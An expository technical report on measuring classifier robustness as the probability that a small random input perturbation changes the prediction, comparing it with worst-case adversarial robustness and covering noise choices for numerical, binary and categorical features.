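# Measuring classifier robustness as the probability that a small input perturbation changes the prediction

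## What the flip probability measures

The flip probability of a classifier at a given input is the probability that a small random change to the input changes the predicted class. It is one measure of robustness, a model's ability to keep its predictions steady when its inputs change slightly. Most research on robustness has instead studied worst-case, or adversarial, robustness, which depends on whether any small change would alter the prediction. A classifier can have flip probabilities close to zero and still fail the worst-case test at every input.

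### Classifiers, neighbourhoods and the definition

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed set of classes. The input might be a photograph stored as pixel values, a row of medical measurements or a list of yes/no answers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) describes the usual set-up, in which the classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The inputs at which the top two scores tie form the decision boundary. A change to the input changes the prediction only if it moves the input across that boundary.

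Such a change is a perturbation. For numerical inputs it is a vector δ added to x, which gives the perturbed input x′ = x + δ. The neighbourhood of x is the set of perturbed inputs that the assessor counts as close to x, for instance all points within some distance ε. (For yes/no features the usual distance is the Hamming distance, the number of features on which two inputs differ.)

A neighbourhood fixes which perturbed inputs are possible but not how likely each one is. That takes a separate choice, the perturbation distribution, which Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, call the input model. Once the assessor has chosen it, the flip probability is

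q(x) = P[f(x′) ≠ f(x)], with x′ drawn from the perturbation distribution around x.

The complement, 1 − q(x), is the probability that the prediction stays the same, usually called probabilistic robustness. The classifier is deterministic here, so all the randomness comes from the perturbation. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) interprets this probability as a long-run frequency, the share of independently perturbed copies of x that keep the original class.

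A simple example shows how much the flip probability depends on the distribution of perturbations. Suppose a lender's classifier approves every applicant with a credit score of at least 50, and one applicant has a score of 52. The recorded score may be wrong by up to 5 points in either direction, with all errors equally likely. The decision flips for errors between −5 and −2, which is 3 points out of a range of 10, so q(x) = 0.3. If small errors are instead more likely than large ones, with the likelihood falling linearly from a peak at zero error to zero at 5 points in either direction, the flip probability drops to 0.18, even though the applicant, the classifier and the neighbourhood are unchanged.

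### The two worst-case questions

An adversarial example is an input in the neighbourhood of x that the classifier puts in a different class from x. Worst-case robustness is the answer to a yes/no question: is the neighbourhood free of adversarial examples? A closely related question is how far away the nearest one lies. That distance is the minimum flip distance,

r(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

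where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation. (By a common convention, reaching the boundary already counts as a flip.) For the loan applicant r(x) is 2 points. Knowing r(x) settles the yes/no question for every radius at once, since the points within distance ε of x include an adversarial example exactly when ε is at least r(x). Neither answer involves the perturbation distribution, and so both are the same for the two versions of the loan example.

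*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expresses both the yes/no question and the probability in terms of one function, which equals 1 if the classifier gets a perturbed input wrong and 0 if not. Worst-case robustness depends on the maximum of this function over the neighbourhood, and probabilistic robustness depends on its average under the perturbation distribution. A single misclassified input makes the maximum 1 but may hardly change the average.

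*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) compares two correctly classified inputs, A and B. The prediction stays the same in 99% of the neighbourhood around A but in only 1% of the neighbourhood around B. Both neighbourhoods contain an adversarial example, so a worst-case measure classes both inputs as "not robust". Yet if all points in the neighbourhood are equally likely, a hundred random perturbations would change the prediction about once at A and about 99 times at B. The paper calls the share of the neighbourhood where the prediction stays the same "average-case robustness".

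Like the yes/no verdict, the minimum flip distance carries little information about how common adversarial examples are, as Webb and colleagues object. It can also rank inputs in the opposite order from the flip probability. For example, two inputs might each lie at the centre of a flat disc of radius 1, with all points in the disc equally likely. In the first disc, a single sliver covering 1% of the area belongs to another class, and its nearest edge is 0.1 from the centre. In the second, the class changes everywhere more than 0.5 from the centre. The second input is five times safer by minimum flip distance, but its flip probability is 75%, compared with 1% for the first, because its safe inner disc covers only a quarter of the area.

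### Chance disturbance and deliberate attack

Which measure to use depends mostly on where the perturbations come from. Sensor noise doesn't target the classifier's weak spots, so the risk depends on how much of the neighbourhood has a different prediction and how often the noise lands there. Wang and colleagues would include attackers who only add random noise to the input. A competent attacker instead searches for adversarial examples, often by following the gradient of the model's loss (the direction in which the error grows fastest), and may find a small region of them that random noise would hit once in a billion tries. A tiny q(x) is therefore weak evidence of robustness to such an attacker. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the ease of finding a misclassified input depends on the search method as well as on the size of the misclassified region.

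The argument for measuring the probability anyway is that people have to decide whether to use classifiers that aren't perfectly robust. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Nobody is likely to train such a network to be perfectly robust, and a network large enough to be useful is probably too large for anyone to prove perfect. A worst-case analysis would therefore either find the network not robust or reach no conclusion, and the manufacturer would still have to decide whether the vehicle is fit for the road. The manufacturer needs to know whether failures are rarer than some tolerable rate. Zhao connects this to reliability engineering, where engineers already state claims about safety-critical systems as failure rates or probabilities of failure per demand. Zhao assigns worst-case measures to security.

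This argument is sound for chance disturbances only if the perturbation distribution resembles what the system will meet in use. Wang and colleagues point out that assessors rarely know the real distribution. The Gaussian and uniform noise common in the literature is illustrative. In principle, each assessor should justify a choice of distribution with evidence about the application, but this is often not feasible. A vehicle's cameras may face both bad weather and vandals with stickers, and the assessor then needs both measures.

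A classifier's robustness figure applies only to a particular type of disturbance, and results can vary widely between types. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested two standard image networks on PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue images in nine classes. The smaller network, ResNet-18, classified 90.68% of the clean images correctly. Its probability of a correct answer was 77.03% under random changes in colour saturation and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but no better under saturation changes (76.89%) and barely better under motion blur (40.74%). For a hospital worried about ageing or badly focused equipment, these numbers are more useful than a proof that some contrived pattern of pixels would fool the network.

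The EU AI Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, also treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 covers unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including through adversarial examples. The article doesn't prescribe a flip probability or a worst-case test, and leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of measurement methods.

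### Where the measure came from

The term "adversarial example" goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that makes the network return a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Their approximate search found a nearly invisible change of this kind for every image they tried. Random noise was much less effective. For one small network trained on handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, produced errors on every training image, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger disturbance, produced none. Their explanation was that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image seldom finds.

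To explain that discrepancy, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) defined both kinds of robustness in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Their adversarial measure is the minimum flip distance r(x). For random noise, they assumed the perturbed input was equally likely to land anywhere on the surface of a sphere centred on x, and took the largest radius at which the probability of a flip stays at or below a chosen level. This measure is close to the flip probability q(x), but it fixes a probability and solves for a distance, whereas q(x) starts from fixed noise and gives a probability. They then related the two distances for linear classifiers, and the 2016 paper by Fawzi and colleagues extended the comparison to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only gently.

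Webb and colleagues made the probability a measure in its own right, and Wang and colleagues credit them with the first formal definition of probabilistic robustness. Webb's group started from formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove that a system never violates a stated property. They asked how probable a violation is under a given input model, rather than whether one is possible. The property can be anything that can be checked by running the network, such as an aircraft controller never steering towards a collision or a classifier's prediction staying the same under perturbation. A violation probability of exactly zero corresponds to the old notion of a verified network, while a value above zero shows how likely failure is, which verification did not measure. Webb's group also supplied an algorithm for estimating very small probabilities, without which the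 measure would have been hard to use on networks that seldom fail.

### What a reported figure must state

A bare figure such as "98.8% robust" is not yet a measurement, because too many choices lie behind it. Anyone who reports a flip probability, or its complement, should state five things:

1. The reference label, meaning the class that a perturbed prediction has to match: the classifier's own prediction for x, or the true class of x.
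2. The neighbourhood, with its distance measure, its radius and the units or scaling of the features.
3. The perturbation distribution, with the reason for choosing it.
4. The estimation method, whether random sampling, a formula, an exact count or a bound. A bound limits the flip probability from one side and is not an estimate of it.
5. The uncertainty, for example a confidence interval, or the approximation error if the figure comes from a formula that is only roughly right for the model in question.

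Two sentences can cover four of the five items and most of the fifth: "We drew 10,000 independent perturbations of this image uniformly from all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of these, 120 changed the model's prediction, so the estimated flip probability is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0% to 1.4%." This example omits only the reason for choosing uniform noise.

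Readers most easily miss whether a paper compares the perturbed prediction with the classifier's original prediction or with the true label, because papers often use the same words for both versions. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods for probabilistic robustness, defines the measure as the probability that the perturbed prediction equals the true label, but then describes it as the probability that the prediction "remains unchanged". Wang and colleagues do the same. The two versions agree when the classifier gets the original input right. If it gives the same wrong answer for the original input and every perturbation, 1 − q(x) is 1 and the true-label figure is 0. Averaged over many inputs, a model with 90% accuracy whose predictions never change would score 100% against its own predictions and 90% against the true labels. The reference label can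 differ even between papers that use the same definition. In their image example, Webb and colleagues compare the perturbed prediction with the network's own output for the original image, while *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), which adopts their definition under the name "probabilistic vulnerability", compares it with the true label. In this report, q(x) uses the classifier's own prediction as the reference unless stated otherwise.

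Standards bodies are moving towards similar requirements. A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) on statistical methods for assessing neural networks would require assessors to document the system's intended domain of use, specify the perturbations it should withstand and, where the method needs it, state the behaviour they expect in response. Its methods include estimating violation probabilities, for which it cites Webb's paper. ISO lists the draft as still under development, with voting closed, so its wording may change. The draft would also require assessors to set the highest acceptable violation probability before they measure, and to justify it from the task and the setting in which the system will run.

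## Choosing the neighbourhood and the noise for numerical inputs

An assessor who reports a flip probability must state five things, three of which they choose before measuring anything: the reference label, the neighbourhood and the perturbation distribution. For numerical inputs, some of these choices can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### The reference label

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, consider three reference labels: the model's own prediction for x, the true class of x, and the true class of the perturbed input. The third is the most natural standard, but perturbed inputs are usually unlabelled, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. In practice the choice is between stability (the prediction stays the same) and continued correctness (the prediction equals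 the true class of x).

All three comparisons agree if the model classifies x correctly and the true class is the same throughout the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood should therefore be small enough that the true class doesn't change within it. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a model that changes its prediction from 6 to 9 is right, but stability and continued correctness both count the change as a failure.

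If the model misclassifies x, a perturbation that changes the prediction can correct it. With two classes and a flip probability of 5%, stability is 95% and continued correctness is 5%. With more than two classes, continued correctness can be below 5% because the new prediction may also be wrong. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) explicitly allows for this case.

Stability alone is a poor target because a network that returns the same class for every input has a flip probability of zero everywhere. Wang, Webb and Rainforth therefore switch to the true label when they score a whole network. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, defend stability for individual decisions, where it may be hard to tell whether the prediction is correct. In their example, an applicant challenges a rejection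 by an insurer's model, and the insurer would like to show that slightly different data would have led to the same result. The insurer could also send fragile cases to a human beforehand. Both positions seem right for their own purpose, but an assessor who reports stability for a whole model should also report its accuracy.

Some papers avoid the problem by leaving out the inputs that the model gets wrong, but each model's score then covers a different set of inputs. One network that Wang and colleagues tested on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, scored 91.06% for robustness, but that score covers only the 21.34% of clean images that the network classified correctly.

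### Norm balls, units and valid values

Most work on numerical inputs measures distance with the L2 or L∞ norm. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any feature. An L2 ball is round, so a large change to one feature limits how much the others can change. An L∞ ball is a cube, so every feature can change by the full radius ε at once.

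A circle and a square of the same radius are similar, but the corresponding ball and cube differ much more when the input has many features. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 features (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so a corner of the L∞ cube is √3,072, or about 55, times as far from the centre as the middle of a face.

The changes a radius allows depend on the units of each feature. In a medical classifier that uses age in years and blood creatinine in mg/dL, an L∞ radius of 1 allows age to change by one year, which is trivial, and creatinine by 1 mg/dL, which roughly doubles a healthy level. If the laboratory reports creatinine in µmol/L instead, the same radius allows a change of only about 1%. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but it assumes that features which vary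 more between patients also have larger errors, which there is no general reason to expect. It's better to set a separate limit for each feature from what is known about its errors. Images have a related problem, because many programs rescale pixel values before the network receives them. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, a radius of 0.063 on the original scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.25 on the rescaled one.

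Noise can also produce impossible values, such as a pixel brighter than white or, in Scher and Trügler's example, a percentage above 100. The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces an impossible value with the nearest valid one. Clipping weakens the noise at the extremes. With uniform noise, a fully white pixel stays unchanged in half of the draws, which halves the average squared change. Images with large white or black areas therefore get an easier test than grey ones. Redrawing impossible values instead keeps the noise strong but, at the extremes, pushes all of it in one direction. Either method is defensible if the real sensor behaves that way, and the report should state which one the assessor used.

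### Why equal sizes are not equal tests

With many features, noise distributions that share a nominal size can differ enormously in how far they move the input. Take an L2 ball of radius R in n dimensions. The part within distance r of the centre is a smaller ball of the same shape, and its share of the volume is

(r/R)ⁿ.

For a flat disc (n = 2), the points within 99% of the radius make up 98% of the area. For a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3072), they make up 0.99³⁰⁷² of the volume, about 4 in 100 trillion. Practically every uniform draw from the ball therefore lies near its surface, so the test in effect covers only perturbations of length about R. The same formula applies to the cube, so almost every draw changes at least one pixel by more than 99% of the limit.

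Gaussian noise adds an independent error with standard deviation σ to each of the n features. The expected squared length of the perturbation is the sum of the n variances, nσ², so its typical length is about σ√n. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7σ, however large n is. When n is large, almost no draws land near the centre, because there is so little volume there, even though the Gaussian density is highest at that point.

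The table compares three kinds of noise on a CIFAR-10 image, all with a nominal size of 16/255 (about 0.063) and before any clipping.

| Noise | Typical length of the perturbation |
|---|---|
| Uniform in an L2 ball of radius 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Uniform in an L∞ ball of radius 0.063 | 2.0 |
| Gaussian with σ = 0.063 | 3.5 |

The Gaussian perturbations are about 55 times as long as those from the L2 ball. An assessor can compare distributions fairly by matching their typical perturbation lengths. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ then matches an L2 ball of radius σ√n or an L∞ ball of radius σ√3.

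Even perturbations of equal length can test a classifier differently, because errors in different features may be correlated. Scher and Trügler trained a small random forest on a two-class version of the Iris flower data and added Gaussian noise to the measurements, either with independent errors or with randomly correlated errors of the same total variance. The robustness of individual predictions differed between the two kinds of noise. On the Ionosphere dataset, with 32 features and a neural network, the correlation made little difference.

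### Evidence for a distribution

Uniform noise is a natural choice when only a limit on the error is known, and Gaussian noise when the error is the sum of many small independent effects. Scher and Trügler propose to go further and describe naturally occurring perturbations with a probability density that can be different for every input. A temperature sensor, for instance, may be noisier at high temperatures than at low ones. The assessor can write the density down as a formula or write a program that generates plausible perturbed inputs, and both require expert knowledge of the application. For numerical features, Scher and Trügler suggest as a starting point a multivariate normal distribution, whose covariance matrix records how large each feature's errors are and how they move together. For categorical features they suggest a table of the probabilities that one value turns into another.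 (Bit-flip noise, which reverses each yes/no feature independently with the same probability, is a simple case.)

In Scher and Trügler's most realistic test, a neural network used ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria was below 10 km. The variables came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that gives a best estimate and ten alternative versions for each time. Scher and Trügler used the spread of those versions to build a separate covariance matrix for each prediction. The flip probability was almost zero for many predictions and never above 50%. An airport could use that information directly, and the distance to the nearest adversarial example would not have revealed it. However, ten versions are little data for estimating the covariance of ten variables. Once their mean is subtracted, they span at most nine dimensions, so there is at least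 one direction in which the estimated noise never moves the input.

Scher and Trügler consider their method suitable only for inputs with few features, because random sampling can't explore a high-dimensional space. This makes it hard to find every failure, but the precision of an estimated probability depends on the number of draws, not the number of features. Specifying the noise is harder than sampling, because a full covariance matrix for a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million distinct entries, and nobody has measured them for a typical camera.

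Many real disturbances have a simpler description. A camera that shakes on a bumpy road rotates or blurs the whole picture. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, describe such changes as functional perturbations, x′ = F_θ(x), where F might be a rotation and θ its angle. They also consider shifts, colour changes and blurring. Ordinary added noise is the special case in which F adds θ to the input. The assessor then needs a distribution only for θ, which may be a single number. A slight rotation can change many pixels by far more than 16/255 while the picture looks almost the same, so a small norm ball would not contain it. The volume problem also disappears. If the angle is uniform between −10° and 10°, half of the draws are rotations of less than 5°. Their formal definition uses the true class as the reference, but the procedure compares outputs with the model's own prediction for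 the original image, so its results measure stability.

Wang, Webb and Rainforth argue that the noise a model encounters in use usually can't be modelled accurately, and that the perturbation distribution should reflect the kind of perturbation the model ought to withstand. They found that robustness under one perturbation distribution transfers well to others, which is reassuring for averages over a dataset and for similar kinds of noise. This can't be true in general, since the tissue classifier described earlier was far more accurate under changes in colour saturation than under motion blur. The Iris experiment also suggests that scores for individual predictions are more sensitive to the choice of distribution than averages are.

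### Searching for the least favourable noise

If the only evidence about the noise is a limit on its size, Wang and colleagues propose to score the model under the least favourable distribution instead of a convenient one. Their measure, non-parametric probabilistic robustness, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. For an input x with true class y it is

inf over ω in 𝒫 of P[f(x + δ) = y], with δ drawn from ω.

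Here 𝒫 is the set of admissible distributions, all confined to the neighbourhood. The infimum is the lowest probability that these distributions give or come arbitrarily close to giving.

Averaged over inputs, the scores have a fixed order:

worst-case ≤ non-parametric ≤ fixed-distribution.

Worst-case robustness is the score at the worst point of the neighbourhood, so no average over the neighbourhood can be lower. The lowest average in a set can't be higher than any other average in that set, but the right-hand inequality holds only if the fixed distribution belongs to 𝒫.

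The result then depends on which distributions 𝒫 contains. If it includes distributions that put all their probability on one point, the least favourable one puts it on an adversarial example, and the measure reduces to worst-case robustness, as Wang and colleagues prove. Allowing only continuous distributions barely helps. Wang and colleagues show that the two measures then differ if the adversarial examples take up no volume, but in neural networks they usually do take up volume. A network's class scores change continuously with the input, so an example that it misclassifies by a clear margin has a small region of other misclassified inputs around it. Continuous distributions concentrated ever more tightly on that region push the score towards zero. To get a figure above the worst case, the assessor has to limit how concentrated the noise can be, and needs evidence for that limit too. Wang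 and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that the measure removes the need for a predefined perturbation distribution, which is true, but it requires a predefined set of distributions instead.

In their experiments, the set is whatever their estimator can represent. The classifier stays fixed, and a small additional network outputs a Gaussian mixture, which is a set of K bell-shaped clouds, each with a weight, a centre and a covariance matrix. To draw a perturbation, the program picks a cloud according to the weights and then draws a point from it. The point has 128 or 256 coordinates, so an interpolation step enlarges it to the size of the image, and a squashing function keeps every pixel change within the radius. Training adjusts the mixture so that its perturbations reduce the margin between the true class's score and the strongest rival's. Gradients can't pass through the random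 choice of a cloud, so training uses a smooth approximation of it. The program then draws perturbations for test images and counts how often the prediction is still correct.

The table gives the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 16/255. The mixture has seven clouds and depends on both the image and its class. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs perturbed to maximise its loss. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

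| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 87.72% | 72.42% |
| Robustness to uniform noise | 97.21% | 99.84% |
| Robustness to Gaussian noise | 95.28% | 99.78% |
| Non-parametric estimate | 76.29% | 95.59% |
| Robustness to AutoAttack | 0.00% | 51.53% |

So noise within the same limit can be far more harmful to the standard network than the usual choices suggest. The expected order held for all 21 combinations of model, dataset and training method in the paper.

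The rows aren't fully comparable. The non-parametric estimate covers only images that the model classifies correctly before perturbation. The fixed-noise scores appear to be accuracy under noise divided by clean accuracy, since a few exceed 100%, which can happen only if noise corrects some wrong predictions. This difference in scoring can't explain the gap for the standard network. Even if Gaussian noise had corrected every misclassified image, removing those corrections would lower the score only from 95.28% to about 81%. The gap after adversarial training is much smaller, about 4 points, and would be explained if noise had corrected one in nine of the misclassified images.

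In the slides, Wang and colleagues describe the fixed-noise scores after adversarial training as saturated and uninformative. These scores help little in ranking models that all score close to 100%. But for a user whose noise really is uniform, a score of 99.84% is both informative and good.

A low non-parametric score also does not account for disturbances outside the neighbourhood. Wang and colleagues tested the same models on common image corruptions at the mildest setting. In 16 of the 21 cases, motion blur did more damage than the estimator's noise. The adversarially trained ResNet18 in the table scored 95.59% on the non-parametric estimate and 89.34% under motion blur.

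### How far the estimate is from the minimum

Any noise that training finds gives a score at or above the true minimum, so the estimate is an upper bound on non-parametric robustness. A score of 76.29% therefore does not mean that the classifier is at least 76% robust whatever the noise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite mixture is less conservative than the ideal measure. They bound the difference by how badly mixtures can approximate an admissible distribution, measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If noise concentrated on a single point is admissible, that distance is 1, its largest possible value, and the bound places no limit on the error.

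Longer training lowers the score. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, the estimate with three clouds fell from 39% after 100 rounds of training to 31% after 300 and 25% after 500, with no sign of levelling off. The main experiments used 50 rounds.

The clearest evidence is a comparison of four versions of the estimator, which differ in what the noise can depend on. For the standard ResNet18 with seven clouds, the scores were:

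| The noise can depend on | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither the image nor its class | 73.25% |
| The class | 64.88% |
| The image | 84.17% |
| Both | 76.27% |

Wang and colleagues prove in the same paper that the lowest score achievable with noise that can depend on the image is no higher than the lowest achievable with noise that can't, because image-dependent noise can always ignore the image. The table gives the scores that training reached, and these are higher for image-dependent noise, so training must have stopped well short of the minimum. The image-dependent version could have copied the noise that scored 73.25%, so its result is at least about 11 points too high. The version that depends on both image and class could have copied the class-dependent noise and reached 64.88%. The headline results use this version, so for this network they are also at least 11 points too high. These figures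 contradict the paper's conclusion that stronger dependence consistently gives lower scores.

The interpolation step also hides much of the classifier's vulnerability. Removing it and letting the mixture act on the pixels directly lowered the class-dependent score from 64.88% to 36.92%. The main experiments leave out this variant because it takes a lot of computation, trains unstably and doesn't extend well to larger images.

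The estimator is still useful for finding noise that makes the model fail often. If it finds a plausible distribution that does this, the assessor knows that a score from uniform or Gaussian noise was too optimistic. Failure to find one may only mean that the search was too short. The search also takes longer than scoring with fixed noise. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 50 rounds of training take about an hour on one graphics card, compared with 2.55 seconds for the Gaussian score.

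### Perturbing the learned distribution instead

Some papers use "robustness" for a measure that perturbs the model instead of the input. In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) study generative classifiers, which learn a joint probability p(c, x) for each class c and set of features x, and predict the class for which p(c, x) is highest. They measure how much the learned distribution can change before the prediction for x changes. The measure is meant for errors caused by too little training data, or by training data that differ from the data the model is used on.

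In the simplest version, they mix the learned distribution with an arbitrary other one, in proportions 1 − ε and ε, and look for the smallest ε at which some mixture changes the prediction. If D is the difference between the joint probabilities of the two leading classes, the answer is

ε = D/(1 + D).

For joint probabilities of 0.12 and 0.02, D is 0.10 and ε is about 0.09. Replacing about 9% of the learned distribution in the most damaging way would be just enough to change the prediction.

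This is closer to a minimum flip distance than to a flip probability, since it measures the size of the smallest harmful change, not how likely that change is. But the distance is between models, so a prediction can be robust in this sense even if a small measurement error would flip it. The later paper *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) perturbs the separate parts of a model and allows other ways of measuring the size of the change. Detavernier and De Bock found that predictions with higher robustness values tended to be correct more often, which makes the measure useful for deciding which predictions to trust, but it can't replace q(x) when the concern is noise in the input.

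## Binary features: Hamming distance and random bit flips

Many classifiers take yes/no features, such as whether a patient smokes, whether an email contains a certain word or whether two people in a social network know each other. A perturbation can only leave such a feature unchanged or reverse it, so a record with n binary features has 2ⁿ possible versions. When n is small, an assessor can list them all and calculate exactly the probability that the prediction changes.

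### Hamming distance and the Hamming ball

Hamming distance counts the features on which two inputs differ, so 11110 and 10111 are at distance 2. The number of inputs at distance exactly i from x is C(n,i), the number of ways to choose i features out of n. The Hamming ball of radius r contains every input up to distance r, including x itself, so its size is

Σ C(n,i), summed over i from 0 to r.

Most of the inputs in a Hamming ball are near its edge, as with the balls for numerical inputs. With 100 features, a ball of radius 5 contains about 79 million inputs, and 95% of them are at distance exactly 5 from the center.

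The running example is a classifier with five binary features that returns class 1 if at least three of them are 1. The input x = 11110 has four ones, so it is in class 1. Flipping any single feature leaves at least three ones, but flipping two of the ones leaves only two. The minimum flip distance r(x) is therefore 2.

In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) use this distance to measure the robustness of a single input. They prove that deciding whether r(x) exceeds a given number is coNP-complete, so no method can be fast for every classifier unless P = NP. They also average r(x) over all possible inputs to score a whole model. For the five-feature classifier, that average is 46/32, or about 1.44.

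### Three ways to flip features at random

The assessor can generate random neighbours of x in three common ways: flip exactly k features chosen at random, draw an input uniformly from the Hamming ball of radius r, or apply bit-flip noise, which flips each feature independently with probability p.

All three flip probabilities depend on s_k(x), the share of inputs at distance k from x that the classifier puts in a different class from x. With exactly k random flips, the flip probability is s_k(x). With a uniform draw from the ball of radius r, it is the average of s_0(x) to s_r(x), weighted by the number of inputs at each distance.

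For bit-flip noise, consider one particular set of k features. The probability that the noise reverses those features and no others is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n,k) such sets, all equally likely, and a share s_k(x) of them changes the prediction. Adding up over k gives

q_p(x) = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ s_k(x), summed over k from 0 to n.

To add noise, we first draw the number of flips from a binomial distribution and then choose which features to flip. The calculation for x = 11110 and p = 0.1 is as follows.

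| Flips (k) | Inputs at this distance | Inputs in the other class | s_k(x) | Probability of k flips | Contribution to q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.59049 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.32805 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 6/10 | 0.07290 | 0.04374 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 4/10 | 0.00810 | 0.00324 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00045 | 0.00045 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

The flip probability under this noise is the sum of the last column, 0.04744. A uniform draw from the ball of radius 1 never changes the prediction. In the ball of radius 2, 6 of the 16 inputs are in the other class, so the flip probability is 6/16, or 37.5%. Excluding x itself makes it 6/15, or 40%, so a report should state whether it counts x. The ball of radius 2 gives a much higher figure than the noise because most of its inputs differ from x in two features, while the noise leaves x unchanged 59% of the time.

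Flipping more bits can make a changed prediction less likely. The share s_k(x) falls from 6/10 at distance 2 to 4/10 at distance 3, because a third flip can turn the fifth feature into a 1 and restore the majority of 1s.

Once the assessor knows every s_k(x), the formula gives the flip probability for any noise rate. In the example, it is 0.15 at p = 0.2 and 0.0006 at p = 0.01. Cutting p from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the flip probability about 80-fold. When p is very small, nearly all changed predictions come from the nearest adversarial examples, so q_p(x) is roughly the number of those examples times p to the power r(x), here 6p². The s_k(x) are hard to find when n is large, but some algorithms count changed predictions without listing every input.

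Bit-flip noise is the natural choice if each feature has its own chance of error and the errors are independent. Sampling uniformly from the Hamming ball of radius r suits an assessor who knows only a limit on the number of errors, but with many features, nearly every sample has the full r errors.

### Sparse data

Plain Hamming distance counts every flip equally, which can be misleading when most features are 0. Suppose a medical record has 1,000 possible diagnosis codes and the patient has 10 of them. Bit-flip noise with p = 0.01 removes 0.1 codes on average and adds 9.9, so a 1% flip rate roughly doubles the number of diagnoses. Flipping exactly k features chosen at random also mostly adds codes, since 99% of the features are 0.

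*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) describes the same effect in networks of linked items. The paper represents a network as a table with a 1 for each linked pair of items and a 0 for each unlinked pair. Cora-ML, a standard dataset, has 2,810 items with about six links each. Flipping each entry with probability p = 0.01 adds about 79,000 random links, or 28 per item, which destroys the structure the classifier relies on.

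They address this by using separate rates, p₋ for changes from 1 to 0 and p₊ for changes from 0 to 1. For the patient above, p₋ = 0.1 and p₊ = 0.001 would remove one code and add one on average. The neighbourhood can also have separate limits, at most r_d deletions and r_a additions. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses the same pair of rates. With separate rates, the formula for q needs the share of changed predictions for each combination of additions and deletions, because the total number of flips no longer determines how likely a perturbed input is.

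In the five-feature example, keeping p₋ at 0.1 and lowering p₊ to 0.01 slightly raises the probability that the prediction changes, from 4.7% to 5.2%, because fewer zeros flip to ones and those flips helped keep the prediction in class 1.

Bojchevski and colleagues chose this noise to build a smoothed classifier, which returns the class most often predicted for noisy copies of the input. The copies must still resemble real data, but this doesn't require realistic error rates. A hospital may miss diagnoses much more often than it invents them, so the assessor needs evidence about both rates.

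### Categories and impossible combinations

A feature with several categories usually enters a model in one-hot form, as a group of binary columns with a 1 in the column for the right category and 0 in the others. Changing a person's blood group from A to B changes two of these columns, so the Hamming distance counts this single change as two. Flipping only one column gives the person either no blood group or two blood groups.

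Random bit flips rarely change a one-hot encoded feature from one valid category to another. With five categories and a flip probability of p = 0.1 per bit, the noise leaves all five columns unchanged 59% of the time. Only 7% of the changed copies have exactly one category. The other 93% have none or several, which is impossible in a real record, so the classifier's behaviour on them has little bearing on its behaviour in use.

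It's better to count and perturb the original categorical features than the binary columns that encode them. For each feature, the assessor keeps the category with probability 1 − p and otherwise picks another, either at random or from a table of likely confusions, and then rebuilds the columns. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) describes a version of the sparsity-aware scheme for features with more than two values.

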